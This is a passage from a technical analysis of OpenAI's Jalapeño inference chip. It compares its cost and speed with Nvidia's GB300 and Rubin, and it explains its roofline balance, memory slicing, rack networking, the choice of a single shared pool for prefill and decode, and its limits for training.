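Efficiency matters much more for the other terms of the formula. If the DeepSeek R1 results held in daily use, 100 megawatts of Jalapeños would produce as many tokens as 167 megawatts of GB300s. Electricity for the additional 67 megawatts would cost about $47 million a year. Building and equipping that capacity would cost $3.3 billion to $4 billion, at the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that Jensen Huang gave in 2025. Spread over five years, that is $670 million to $800 million a year, at least fourteen times the cost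 of the electricity. OpenAI would also avoid the wait for a larger grid connection.

This comparison assumes that a megawatt of Jalapeño systems costs as much as a megawatt of Nvidia systems. If Jalapeño were 1.67 times as expensive per megawatt, the saving on equipment would disappear, although OpenAI would still get more tokens from its limited power. A chip could also be cheaper but produce fewer tokens per watt, which would waste power, the data center's most limited resource. Shan and colleagues report that Huang warned about this at the trade show Computex, saying it makes no sense to choose the wrong architecture just because its chips are cheaper.

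$N$ is also the number of tokens OpenAI actually serves, which can be well below what the chips could produce. If the chips are busy only half the time, the hardware cost per token doubles.

OpenAI also pays once to design each chip, as it pays once for each training run. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI spent heavily on the project but give no amount. If the design had cost $500 million, an invented figure, it would add $6,250 to the cost of each chip in a first deployment of 80,000, or about $2,100 in a deployment of 240,000. The second generation, already far along in development, has its own design cost. Such a chip program therefore pays off only at large volumes.

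### Tokens per dollar against Nvidia's Rubin

In February 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia delivered the best performance per dollar for inference. By August, an outside estimate by Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño's output tokens per dollar at almost the same number as that of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new system built around its Rubin GPUs. They counted the total cost of ownership, which includes running the equipment as well as buying it.

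Jalapeño achieved this without speculative decoding, which was used for the Rubin results. In speculative decoding, a small model or an added part of the large one guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, reading the weights once produces several tokens. Shan and colleagues estimate the saving at roughly three to five times per token. They expect Jalapeño to become cheaper than Rubin once OpenAI adds the technique.

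That is plausible, but dividing Jalapeño's cost by three to five would be too optimistic. Checking guesses takes extra arithmetic. A chip that serves only a few users at a time has capacity to spare for this, because it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Large batches leave less spare capacity, so the saving should shrink where tokens are cheapest. Rubin's software was also at an early stage in July, when Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published the results used in the comparison, and Nvidia will improve it. For now the estimate supports rough equality on cost, which gives a company little financial reason to prefer Jalapeño. A company short of power would have a stronger reason, since Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt than Rubin.

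Part of Jalapeño's advantage on cost has nothing to do with engineering. Shan and colleagues point out that OpenAI is exchanging Nvidia's high profit margins for Broadcom's, which are lower "though still high". A supplier's price is its production cost divided by one minus its gross margin:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{production cost}}{1 - \text{margin}}$$

To use invented figures again, if a chip costs $10,000 to make, a supplier with a 75 percent margin sells it for $40,000, and one with a 50 percent margin sells it for $20,000. The buyer gets twice as many of the same chip for its money from the second supplier. But a low margin can't make up for a poor or late chip. Shan and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer than OpenAI without building successful programs.

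Memory prices also affect suppliers' margins, and are already holding down Broadcom's margin on custom chips. Suppose memory makes up $4,000 of the $10,000 production cost and its price doubles, so the chip costs $14,000 to make. If neither supplier raises its price, the margin falls from 50 to 30 percent for the supplier charging $20,000, but only from 75 to 65 percent for the one charging $40,000.

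Rubin uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, so expensive memory doesn't favor either design. But Broadcom has a thinner margin than Nvidia, so it will come under pressure to raise its price sooner, and it could do so for later generations of the chip. Nvidia has more room to lower its prices if Jalapeño starts to take business from it. OpenAI would gain from such a cut much sooner than from Jalapeño itself, because it will still be buying large numbers of Nvidia chips when Jalapeño reaches full production. But the cut would also weaken the case for moving more inference onto its own chip.

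Shan and colleagues estimate that the network linking the Jalapeños makes up only about 10 percent of the system's cost. Hock Tan said in The Standard that Broadcom earns a better margin on network switches than on custom chips. That shouldn't matter much to OpenAI, because the network is such a small share of the cost.

### Why speed needs a target of its own

A low cost per token doesn't guarantee a quick answer, because larger batches save money but slow each user down. For the imaginary model from the first section, with 10,000-token conversations and a chip that costs $3.60 an hour to own and run, the trade-off looks like this:

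| Users in the batch | Time per round | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 ms | 97 | $10.30 |
| 10 | 13.3 ms | 75 | $1.33 |
| 50 | 26.4 ms | 38 | $0.53 |
| 200 | 75.5 ms | 13 | $0.38 |

Increasing the batch from one user to ten cuts the cost per token by almost nine-tenths and slows each user down by less than a quarter. Going from 50 to 200 saves another 15 cents per million tokens, but each answer takes almost three times as long. Past a certain size, a bigger batch saves very little money, because reading the weights already takes so little time per user and the chip spends its time rereading everyone's KV cache. On a busy system, users may also wait longer for the first token because their prompts have to queue for processing.

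Real chips show the same pattern. In OpenAI's tests with DeepSeek R1, Nvidia's GB300 processed 11,781 tokens per second per kilowatt at peak throughput. At its fastest setting, where each user got 169 tokens per second, it processed only 118 per kilowatt, about a hundredth as much. OpenAI could therefore already offer faster answers on Nvidia's chips, up to that speed, by giving up most of their output.

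People chatting with a model have little use for the extra speed. A 300-token answer takes 1.8 seconds at 169 tokens per second and 0.4 seconds at 700, the top speed Jalapeño reached with DeepSeek R1, and both are faster than anyone can read. The coding agent described earlier writes 25,000 tokens per task and must finish each step before starting the next. Writing them takes about 148 seconds at 169 tokens per second and 36 seconds at 700. OpenAI gives this as a reason for building a fast chip, since delays at each step can add up over a task.

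Those times cover only the time the model spends generating tokens. If opening files and running tests took another 100 seconds, the whole task would drop from 248 seconds to 136, so a chip with four times the decode speed would make the agent less than twice as fast. Jalapeño reached 700 tokens per second only while serving one request at a time, which is the most expensive way to run it.

Even so, customers may find the higher price worth paying. Saving 112 seconds is worth about $3 for a programmer who costs $100 an hour and does nothing else while waiting, while writing 25,000 tokens costs 26 cents even at the one-user price in the table. The speed is worth less when programmers run several agents at once or leave them working overnight, because nobody is waiting for the next token.

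### OpenAI's complaints about Nvidia's speed

OpenAI was looking for faster hardware well before it unveiled Jalapeño. Reuters' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026) cited seven people who said the company was unhappy with how fast Nvidia's hardware answered certain requests, such as those involving software development or AI systems communicating with other software. The problem was most visible in Codex, and one source said OpenAI staff blamed some of the tool's weakness on Nvidia's GPUs.

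A few days earlier, on a call with reporters on 30 January, Sam Altman had said that customers using the coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work", while speed mattered less to casual ChatGPT users. He named OpenAI's deal with Cerebras as one way to meet the demand for speed.

Both companies played down the story. Altman wrote on X that Nvidia makes "the best AI chips in the world" and that he hoped to remain a huge customer, as *OpenAI’s Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World* (Gallagher, 2026) reported the same day. Nvidia said customers chose it for inference because it offered the best performance and total cost at scale. These statements don't contradict the anonymous sources, because a chip can be the cheapest way to serve large batches and still be too slow for one programmer waiting on an agent. The GB300's results with DeepSeek R1 fit that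 description. Altman also had a reason to be polite, since OpenAI was negotiating an investment of up to $100 billion from Nvidia at the time.

The complaints are weaker evidence of why OpenAI built Jalapeño. Reuters dates the search for alternatives to 2025, after design work on Jalapeño had begun. The search also focused on chips with large amounts of SRAM, a very fast but costly memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Jalapeño instead keeps its model weights in HBM, as Nvidia's GPUs do. OpenAI talked to two makers of SRAM-heavy chips, Cerebras and Groq, but its talks with Groq ended when Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for $20 billion.

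One of Reuters' sources said the new, faster hardware would eventually cover about 10 percent of OpenAI's inference needs. If so, a chip that was only fast would have been of little use for the other 90 percent, where cost matters more. OpenAI wanted Jalapeño to have both the throughput of the leading AI accelerators and response times closer to those of the fastest specialized systems.

In August, OpenAI described this goal in terms of three levels of service. It wanted to run its "ultra-fast" mode as efficiently as earlier hardware ran the fast mode, run the fast mode as efficiently as earlier hardware ran batched work, and make batched work more efficient as well. The DeepSeek R1 results come close to this goal. At 169 tokens per second for each user, the GB300's maximum speed, Jalapeño processed 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt, slightly more than the GB300 did at its most efficient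 setting.

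## Designing the chip around inference

According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI wanted both cheap tokens and fast answers from one chip, so it judged the design by how soon the last token of an answer arrives and how many tokens the system produces per joule, not by throughput per chip. The batch size a chip needs to work efficiently depends on the ratio of its arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth.

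### Counting operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a computation performs for each byte it reads from memory. The usual way to apply it is the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses to compare chips:

$$\text{operations per second} \le \min(P,\; B\,I)$$

Here $P$ is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, $B$ is its memory bandwidth and $I$ is the arithmetic intensity of the work. The two limits are equal when $I = P/B$, the chip's critical intensity. Below it the chip waits for memory, and above it arithmetic is the limit. Jalapeño performs up to 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and reads up to 15.4 terabytes per second:

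$$\frac{13.4 \times 10^{15}}{15.4 \times 10^{12}} \approx 870\ \text{operations per byte}$$

Using a weight for one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, so each token requires four operations per byte. When Jalapeño decodes for a single user, its arithmetic units are therefore busy at most 0.5 percent of the time. Each additional request in the batch adds four operations per byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit at about 218 requests (870 divided by 4).

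Prefill passes that point with a single user. A 2,000-token prompt requires 8,000 operations for every byte of weights, nine times the critical intensity. Below 218 tokens, memory bandwidth would also limit prefill on Jalapeño. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, found the same shift for short prompts in its model of an Nvidia GPU.

Training is much further above Jalapeño's critical intensity. Suppose one training step covers 8 million tokens, split among 500 copies of the model, so that each copy uses its weights for 16,000 tokens. Even with 16-bit weights, where each byte read is used in only one operation per token, that is 18 times the critical intensity. A training chip can therefore keep many arithmetic units busy for each byte it reads, but most of those units would be idle during decode.

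In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Google engineers Ma and Patterson (2026) write that inference chips used to be scaled-down training chips. As of January, they wrote, nobody had yet designed a GPU or a TPU, Google's AI chip, solely for LLM inference. They also report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

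The same calculation for Nvidia's recent GPUs shows where OpenAI departed from this trend:

| Chip | 4-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth | Critical intensity | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | 13.4 quadrillion | 15.4 TB/s | 870 | 218 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 quadrillion | 22 TB/s | 1,590 | 398 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra (in the GB300) | 15 quadrillion | 8 TB/s | 1,875 | 469 |

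The Blackwell figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Rubin's arithmetic speed is twice the figure Shan and colleagues give for one of its two dies. Its bandwidth figure comes from zartbot's *重新设计推理芯片*, an engineer's analysis of OpenAI's slides.

Jalapeño reaches its arithmetic limit with about half as many requests as the Nvidia chips, but it isn't extremely specialized for decoding. JAX's *All About Rooflines* gives a critical intensity of about 240 for a Google TPU, which corresponds to a batch of about 240 tokens with 16-bit weights. Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates 295 tokens for another accelerator. Nvidia's newest GPUs have shifted toward more arithmetic relative to memory bandwidth, while OpenAI stayed near the older ratio.

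The figure of 218 requests depends on 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, Jalapeño performs 3.4 quadrillion operations per second, about a quarter of its 4-bit speed, and needs about 110 requests. The 4-bit speed is for a revised version, B0, which was still at the factory in August. OpenAI's published tests used the earlier A0 version.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate counts only the weights, but decode also has to read every user's KV cache. At 4 bits per weight, the imaginary 100-billion-weight model takes up 50 gigabytes. Jalapeño has about 232 gigabytes of memory (216 gibibytes), which leaves room for the KV caches of about 55 conversations of 10,000 tokens, a quarter of the 218 it needs. Reading the weights and these caches takes 15 milliseconds per round, while the multiplications with the weights take less than one millisecond.

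According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, memory bandwidth limits the attention part of decode at any batch size because each request has its own cache. Models that compress the cache have less data to read, so they come closer to being limited by arithmetic instead.

Many current models also use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in most layers and sends each token to eight. A batch of 218 tokens gives each expert about seven on average, so the chip does very little computation with each expert's weights after reading them. Giving each expert 218 tokens would take a batch of about 7,000.

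Speculative decoding lowers the number of requests needed to reach the limit. In the version OpenAI described at Hot Chips, a small draft model guesses seven tokens and the large model then produces up to eight in one pass. Each request supplies eight tokens every time the chip reads the weights, so the number of requests needed falls from 218 to about 27. Finn writes in *The economics of speculative decoding* that in models without experts, wrong guesses add almost no time as long as the arithmetic units are idle. With a mixture of experts, the guessed tokens may go to different experts, and the chip then has to read more weights to check them.

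The formula also leaves out the time that cores and chips spend waiting for each other. OpenAI concentrated much of the design on this.

### Why more bandwidth isn't enough

A trillion-weight model takes half a terabyte at 4 bits per weight. With more than a petabyte per second of combined bandwidth, a rack of 128 Jalapeños could read the whole model over 2,000 times a second. OpenAI estimated the resulting limit at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second for each user without speculative decoding, and acknowledged that the real system stays well below it. By zartbot's estimate, most serving software on Nvidia's B300 reaches only 100 to 200 for a model of this size.

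Small delays explain much of the gap. At 1,000 tokens per second, the system has one millisecond for each token. If the model has 60 layers, that leaves about 17 microseconds per layer. If cores wait one microsecond at five points in every layer, they lose 0.3 milliseconds per token, almost a third of the time available.

GPUs hide such delays by keeping many groups of threads ready and switching to another group when one is waiting for data. As zartbot explains, a few requests don't provide enough groups to switch between, so the cores sit idle even though neither arithmetic nor memory has reached its limit. A large batch would keep the cores busy but slow down each user's response. OpenAI tried to remove the delays instead.

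### How Jalapeño avoids waiting

In a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory through a large shared cache. This is convenient for programmers, but requests have to queue for the shared paths, and some travel a long way across the chip. Zartbot reports that crossing from one part of the cache to another on Blackwell can add nearly 400 clock cycles, which is roughly 0.2 microseconds. Jalapeño has no such shared cache. Tom's Hardware reports that it has 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of HBM. If the memory and bandwidth are divided evenly, each core slice has 3.4 gibibytes of memory and reads it at 240 gigabytes per second over a short path that other cores don't use.

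The software decides in advance which slice will hold which weights and which part of the KV cache, and the data stays there. Prefill writes the cache where decode will need it, so the cache doesn't have to move when the chip switches between the two phases. When it switches, the chip changes how much of its arithmetic, memory and network is active.

The slices still have to exchange results. When several each compute part of a sum, they have to add the parts together before the next step. On a GPU this can require a fence, a point at which cores wait until earlier memory writes are visible to all the other cores. The cores run independently, so the hardware has to check each one, and the rest wait for the slowest. Jalapeño has a separate network for these common exchanges and a general one for everything else, so the sums don't queue behind other traffic. The cores can often keep calculating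 during an exchange.

Jalapeño's cores also differ from those of most AI accelerators, which have memory beside the core that software fills explicitly, with barriers that stop the core until the data arrives. Jalapeño's cores have an ordinary cache and can execute instructions out of order, so an instruction whose data is ready can run before an earlier one that is still waiting. Shan and colleagues write that this avoids fixed delays, which matter most when each core has little work.

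A grid of arithmetic units called a systolic array does the multiplications. Weights stay in the grid while the tokens' numbers stream through it, as in Google's TPUs. A large grid is efficient only if the model's matrices fit it. In a hypothetical example, a 300-column matrix needs two passes through a 256-column grid and fills only 59 percent of the space. The same matrix needs five passes through a 64-column grid but fills 94 percent of the space. Jalapeño supports smaller matrix sizes than the TPU, so it should waste less time on small batches and on models whose matrices fit a large grid poorly.

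The 700-watt rating reflects OpenAI's shortage of power, and the chip's lower arithmetic speed helps make it possible. For decode, the most important specification is probably bandwidth per watt. Jalapeño gets 22 gigabytes per second for each watt of rated power, compared with less than 6 for Blackwell Ultra and about 10 to 12 for Rubin.

### Linking 128 and 2,048 chips

A large model needs many chips, for speed as well as capacity. Three Jalapeños could hold the trillion-weight model, but reading all its weights would take them about 11 milliseconds. Spreading the weights over 128 chips cuts this to 0.25 milliseconds, but that only helps if the chips can combine their results quickly at every layer.

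The messages between chips are small. If a token's intermediate result is a list of 7,000 numbers at two bytes each, the message is 14 kilobytes, which a link carrying 600 gigabytes per second transfers in about 0.02 microseconds. If a switch adds half a microsecond of delay, that delay matters far more than the speed of the link. Ma and Patterson make the same point about decode in general, and contrast it with training, where network designers aimed for bandwidth.

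Within a rack, each of the 128 Jalapeños has 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to six Broadcom switch chips. Each connects to all six, so a message between any two Jalapeños passes through only one switch. This network is for splitting individual matrices across chips, which requires the chips to exchange data in every layer.

A second network joins 16 racks into a domain of 2,048 chips, with 200 gigabytes per second for each chip. This larger domain suits mixture-of-experts models because the experts can sit on different chips and serve requests from the whole domain, which makes it easier to reach the thousands of requests such a model needs. Shan and colleagues see the domain partly as insurance for models of 10 to 20 trillion weights or contexts of 2 to 4 million tokens. At 4 bits per weight, a 20-trillion-weight model takes up 10 terabytes, a third of the memory in one rack.

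### One chip or separate pools

Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. A request goes to the prefill pool first, and its KV cache then travels over the network to the decode pool. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls this the industry standard.

Separate pools keep a long prompt from interrupting other users' answers, because the chips writing those answers do no prefill. Operators can also tune each pool for its own work, or even build it from different hardware, as *Crossflow* (2026) explains. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) credits two early systems of this kind with serving 4.48 times as many requests at the same level of service. In the abstract of QCon San Francisco's *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (2026), Cerebras, which runs prefill and decode on different types of hardware,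 says the approach can raise throughput up to fivefold.

OpenAI chose a single type of chip and runs all phases on the same pool. Its main argument is that the mix of work keeps changing. The chat in the earlier example has about seven prompt tokens per answer token. The coding agent has about three if the system keeps its KV cache between steps, and 118 if it reprocesses the whole history at each step. The best division between prefill and decode chips therefore depends on what users are doing and how often the cache is still available.

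Let $C_p$ and $C_d$ be the numbers of chips in the prefill and decode pools, and let $w_p$ and $w_d$ be the chip-seconds that an average request needs in each phase. With separate pools, the number of requests the system can serve per second is

$$R_{\text{separate}} = \min\left(\frac{C_p}{w_p},\; \frac{C_d}{w_d}\right), \qquad R_{\text{shared}} = \frac{C_p + C_d}{w_p + w_d}$$

Suppose an operator has 100 chips, and each request needs one chip-second of prefill and one of decode. A shared pool serves 50 requests per second, and so do separate prefill and decode pools of 50 chips each. If the average request changes to half a chip-second of prefill and one and a half of decode, the shared pool still serves 50. The separate pools serve only about 33, because the decode chips are full while two-thirds of the prefill capacity is idle.

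Specialized chips might make up for this. If they were 30 percent faster at their own phase, the separate pools would serve 65 requests per second with the original mix and 43 with the new one, compared with 50 for the shared pool. The choice depends on how much the mix changes and how much faster the specialized chips are. OpenAI hasn't published figures for either, so outsiders can't check its decision.

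OpenAI also argued at Hot Chips that an idle chip still uses power for its memory, connections and network. Jalapeño can instead switch off the parts it doesn't need in a given phase. Those parts still take up silicon, so a chip that handles both phases can leave arithmetic capacity unused during decode and bandwidth unused during prefill.

The third argument is about how long it takes to move the KV cache. In the 50-step coding task, sending the whole cache to a decode chip at every step would move about 970 gigabytes. This takes 1.6 seconds in total over a single 600-gigabyte-per-second link, while writing the agent's 25,000 tokens takes 36 seconds at Jalapeño's top speed with DeepSeek R1. If eight chips share the cache, the delay drops to 0.2 seconds. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that systems can also send the cache layer by layer during prefill,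 which can keep the transfer from adding any delay.

The links OpenAI has built are fast enough that the transfer delay is a weak reason to avoid separate pools. The delay would matter more on a slower network. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) notes that separate pools assume plenty of GPUs and fast connections, and OpenAI plans to have both. However, moving the cache uses energy and adds another point where the system can fail.

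Speculative decoding is a better argument for keeping OpenAI's inference work in one pool of chips. The draft model and the large model alternate several hundred times in a long answer, and each has to wait for the other. If they ran in separate pools, the delays could use up the time speculative decoding saves. But this only requires the two models to share chips during decode, so prefill could still have its own pool.

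OpenAI's choice surprised Shan and colleagues, since Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain a lot from separate pools even when all the chips are identical. They think separate pools can still be better when demand is "sufficiently large, stable, and predictable", especially on GPUs that need large batches. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so its demand is large and its hourly traffic may be fairly predictable, but a new product or model can change the mix of traffic within weeks.

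OpenAI could still divide its Jalapeños into pools later by changing the software, but every pool would have the same type of chip. Even *SPAD*, which argues for two types, found that the advantage of its prefill chip shrinks and eventually reverses as prompts get very long, because memory becomes the bottleneck. Coding agents produce many such prompts.

Nvidia has gone further toward specialized hardware with LPX, a separate rack for low-latency inference. By Nvidia's figures, a tray of eight LPX chips reads its on-chip memory at 1.2 petabytes per second, about ten times the bandwidth of eight Jalapeños. But that memory holds only 4 gigabytes per tray, compared with about 1,860 gigabytes of HBM in a Jalapeño tray. A trillion-weight model would fill the on-chip memory of 125 LPX trays. OpenAI gave up some of that speed so that every chip could also serve large batches and long conversations.

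### How the design could go wrong

Jalapeño depends on prefetching, or requesting data before the core needs it. At 240 gigabytes per second and a delay of 100 nanoseconds (the upper end of the range Ma and Patterson give for HBM), each slice must have about 24 kilobytes in transit at all times. The core runs out of work if requests go out too late, and data that arrives too early can push something useful out of the cache. As TechInsights points out, memory that software fills explicitly is more predictable than a cache. OpenAI uses Codex to search for a good prefetching pattern for each matrix size.

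Each new model family also needs new kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as attention. For example, OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's form of attention until it prepared the benchmark, when Codex wrote them. Some of Jalapeño's kernels are about 3,000 lines long, and they have to specify where data sits and when cores exchange it. On a GPU, the hardware handles more of this.

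This would be a serious weakness if human engineers had to do all the work, but OpenAI's results with AI help are encouraging so far. Within two months, it got three freely downloadable models, one of them its own, running at high performance, although none was part of the chip's original production plan. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput at some settings more than double in less than two weeks. Such a large gain shows that OpenAI can improve its software quickly, and that the software was still unfinished in August.

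OpenAI usually knows the design of its models long before release, so it can write the kernels in advance. It also has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5 percent, so engineers can test code without real chips. If the kernels for a new model were late anyway, OpenAI could serve it on Nvidia's GPUs, but its Jalapeños would have to keep running older models. AI-written code can contain errors that make answers worse without causing a crash. OpenAI runs correctness checks on its kernels, and Shan and colleagues confirmed that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these three models scored about as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips.

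Better software can't change a chip's balance between arithmetic and memory. OpenAI settled on the basic architecture in late 2024, and the chip will reach large volumes only in late 2027, so OpenAI had to anticipate models about three years ahead. Most of the trends that Ma and Patterson list should suit the chip. Mixtures of experts, long contexts and long chains of reasoning, for example, all need more memory or bandwidth. *FengHuang* (2025) adds that even prefill is coming to depend more on memory, because models are using fewer of their weights for each token.

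Text diffusion models produce many tokens at once and then refine them over several passes, so they need more arithmetic but hardly any extra bandwidth. Jalapeño would lose its main advantage over GPUs on these models, but its peak 4-bit arithmetic per watt would still be nearly 80 percent higher than Blackwell Ultra's and at least close to Rubin's. A model that lost too much quality at 4 bits could be a bigger problem, because Jalapeño would have to run it at 8 bits, with a quarter of the arithmetic speed and twice as many bytes to read for every weight.

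## Leaving training to other chips

A chip with faster 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic would work better for models that need the extra precision, and it could also train them. OpenAI could have started with a chip for training, a chip for inference, or a chip for both.

Nvidia's Rubin handles both training and inference (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*). A chip like that would have been the most flexible choice, because OpenAI could have switched it between the two jobs. But much of the extra arithmetic capacity would have sat idle during decode, and the team would have had to write software for training as well as for inference.

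A training chip would have targeted OpenAI's larger expense. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, more than twice its projected spending on inference. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024) reported that demand was then greater for training chips, though analysts expected demand for inference chips to overtake it.

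The best argument against starting with training is probably the risk. A late or unreliable new training chip can delay the next model, whereas OpenAI can keep serving its models on GPUs if an inference chip disappoints. First designs sometimes fail, and Reuters' *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, from February 2025, warned that a faulty chip would force OpenAI to find the problem and repeat the tape-out, after which finished chips normally take about six months to arrive.

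The team's small size was also a good reason to limit the chip to inference. Reuters reported that the team had about 20 people in October 2024 and 40 the following February, while a program as broad as Google's or Amazon's would have taken hundreds of engineers. Industry sources told Reuters that designing one version of an ambitious chip could cost $500 million, and that software and surrounding equipment could double that.

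### Conflicting reports about the first chip

OpenAI at first considered chips for both training and inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI reportedly builds custom AI chips as it embraces AMD*. Sources told both Reuters and Bloomberg that the company had settled on inference by the end of October 2024. IEEE ComSoc's *Reuters & Bloomberg* (2024) summarizes the Bloomberg report.

Reuters's February 2025 story called the processor a "training-focused chip", but further down said that it could both train and run models and that OpenAI would use it mainly to run them. The first description is probably a mistake, since it contradicts the rest of the story and Reuters's report from four months earlier. The claim that the chip could do both is more plausible, because Reuters described a systolic array with high-bandwidth memory and extensive networking, and Google trains models on TPUs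 with a similar design.

OpenAI has not repeated that claim in its announcements. When the company and Broadcom presented their partnership in October 2025, the host of OpenAI's podcast asked what its own chips would make possible "for inference and for training". Sam Altman replied that he wanted the most intelligence from each unit of energy, and did not mention training. At the launch, OpenAI called Jalapeño a "blank-slate design for modern LLM inference". HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* reports that Richard Ho called it "a very general purpose device", but he was talking about a chip tuned for language models, and a chip can run many different models without being able to train them.

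### The search for "underserved" workloads

Greg Brockman gave a reason for the choice in the same podcast episode, which OpenAI (2025) released on 13 October. He said that there were many incredible chips, each with its niche, and that OpenAI had been looking for "specific workloads that we feel are underserved". It wanted to build for needs it saw coming but found hard to meet through other companies. Brockman didn't name the workload in that answer, but Altman had said earlier in the episode that OpenAI began to consider a chip just for inference once it understood how much inference capacity the world would need.

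Brockman's frustration with suppliers began earlier. In 2017, after finding that larger systems gave better results, OpenAI began telling chip start-ups what future models would look like. "A lot of them just didn't listen to us," he said. Designing a chip let OpenAI act on its own predictions about future models.

His argument fits inference much better than training. GPUs already served training well, and in the same episode Altman praised them for the flexibility that allows fast research. For inference, they were efficient with large batches but slow for a programmer waiting on an agent. Other companies were working on inference too. In January 2026, Microsoft released Maia 200, its first chip and system optimized for inference. According to a comment on the IEEE ComSoc page, Microsoft said it delivered 30 percent more performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet. Inference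 was less neglected by the time OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño than when the design began, although a chip that was both fast and cheap to run would still have been unusual.

### What training needs from a chip

Hock Tan said on the podcast that a training chip needs more computing power and a stronger network, while an inference chip has more memory and faster access to it relative to its computing power. Jalapeño has the balance he described for inference, but that doesn't show whether it could train a model.

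Training takes far more memory per weight. Most large models learn with some version of Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight $w$, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

This leaves out a small correction for the first steps. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives each weight its own step size. In a common arrangement, a weight takes two bytes, its gradient two, a more precise copy of the weight four, and the two averages eight together. That makes 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for a 4-bit weight in inference. The imaginary 100-billion-weight model would need 1.6 terabytes of memory.

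The backward pass also needs intermediate results from every layer. If each of the model's 80 layers keeps 300 kilobytes per token, the total is 24 megabytes, more than 70 times the size of the token's KV cache entry. A training step with 500,000 tokens would fill 12 terabytes. The system can store less and recompute the rest, but this can increase the arithmetic by as much as a third.

Jalapeño has enough memory for this. A rack of 128 chips has about 30 terabytes, and the example needs less than 14.

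Precision is a more serious question, because each update changes a weight only slightly and a format with few digits can round the change away. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 therefore leaves it at 1, even if the addition is repeated a thousand times. To avoid losing these updates, training systems keep a 32-bit copy of the weights.

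According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño has 32-bit vector units. These could handle the updates, but most of the work in training is large matrix multiplication. OpenAI designed the matrix engine around compact formats in which a block of numbers shares a scale, and the engine's speed drops sharply above 4 bits. ServeTheHome mentions a 16-bit multiplier among the circuits that OpenAI's AI tools improved, but OpenAI hasn't published a 16-bit speed for the matrix engine. Some models can be trained at 8 bits, but this needs care.

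The network inside a Jalapeño system is fast enough for a fairly large training run. Suppose 16 racks, or 2,048 chips, each hold a copy of the 100-billion-weight model and share 8 million tokens per step. The forward and backward passes together take about six operations per weight per token. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, the time for a step is

$$\frac{6 \times 10^{11} \times 8 \times 10^{6}}{2{,}048 \times 3.4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.7\ \text{seconds}$$

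Each chip holds 1.6 gigabytes of gradients. To combine them with the gradients from the other 15 racks, it sends nearly twice that amount, which takes 15 milliseconds at 200 gigabytes per second, or less than 1 percent of the step. At this pace, the system would process 10 trillion tokens in 25 days.

Connecting several such systems would be harder. The only links that Shan and colleagues describe beyond the 2,048 chips are ordinary data-center connections of 400 gigabits per second for every eight chips, or about 6 gigabytes per second per chip. If ten systems trained a trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses 100 billion weights per token, with the same 8 million tokens per step, each step would need 0.17 seconds of arithmetic. Exchanging gradients between the systems would take about 0.28 seconds, even if each system combined its own gradients first. Using more tokens per step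 would reduce the problem, as would a faster network, if OpenAI has one that it hasn't described.

Training software may be the biggest gap. A chip that breaks while serving a model interrupts the requests on its part of the system, but one that breaks during a training run holds up all the chips working on the same update. If each of 20,000 chips failed once every five years, one would fail about every two hours. The software has to detect failures, including chips that return wrong numbers without crashing, and restart the run from a recently saved state. Nvidia's customers have used its training software for years.

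The Jalapeño team started its software from scratch. The programs it has shown are for serving, including an engine called Teacup and a method that keeps the whole inference loop on the chip. OpenAI hasn't said whether it has kernels for the backward pass. Researchers keep changing the operations in their models, and training requires a backward version of each new operation as well as a forward one. Codex may make these programs quick to write, but debugging a failed training run could still take weeks.

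Jalapeño could therefore probably train some models, and no published specification rules this out. But each chip would do less arithmetic than a GPU, and training would need software that OpenAI may not have written.

### What OpenAI keeps buying

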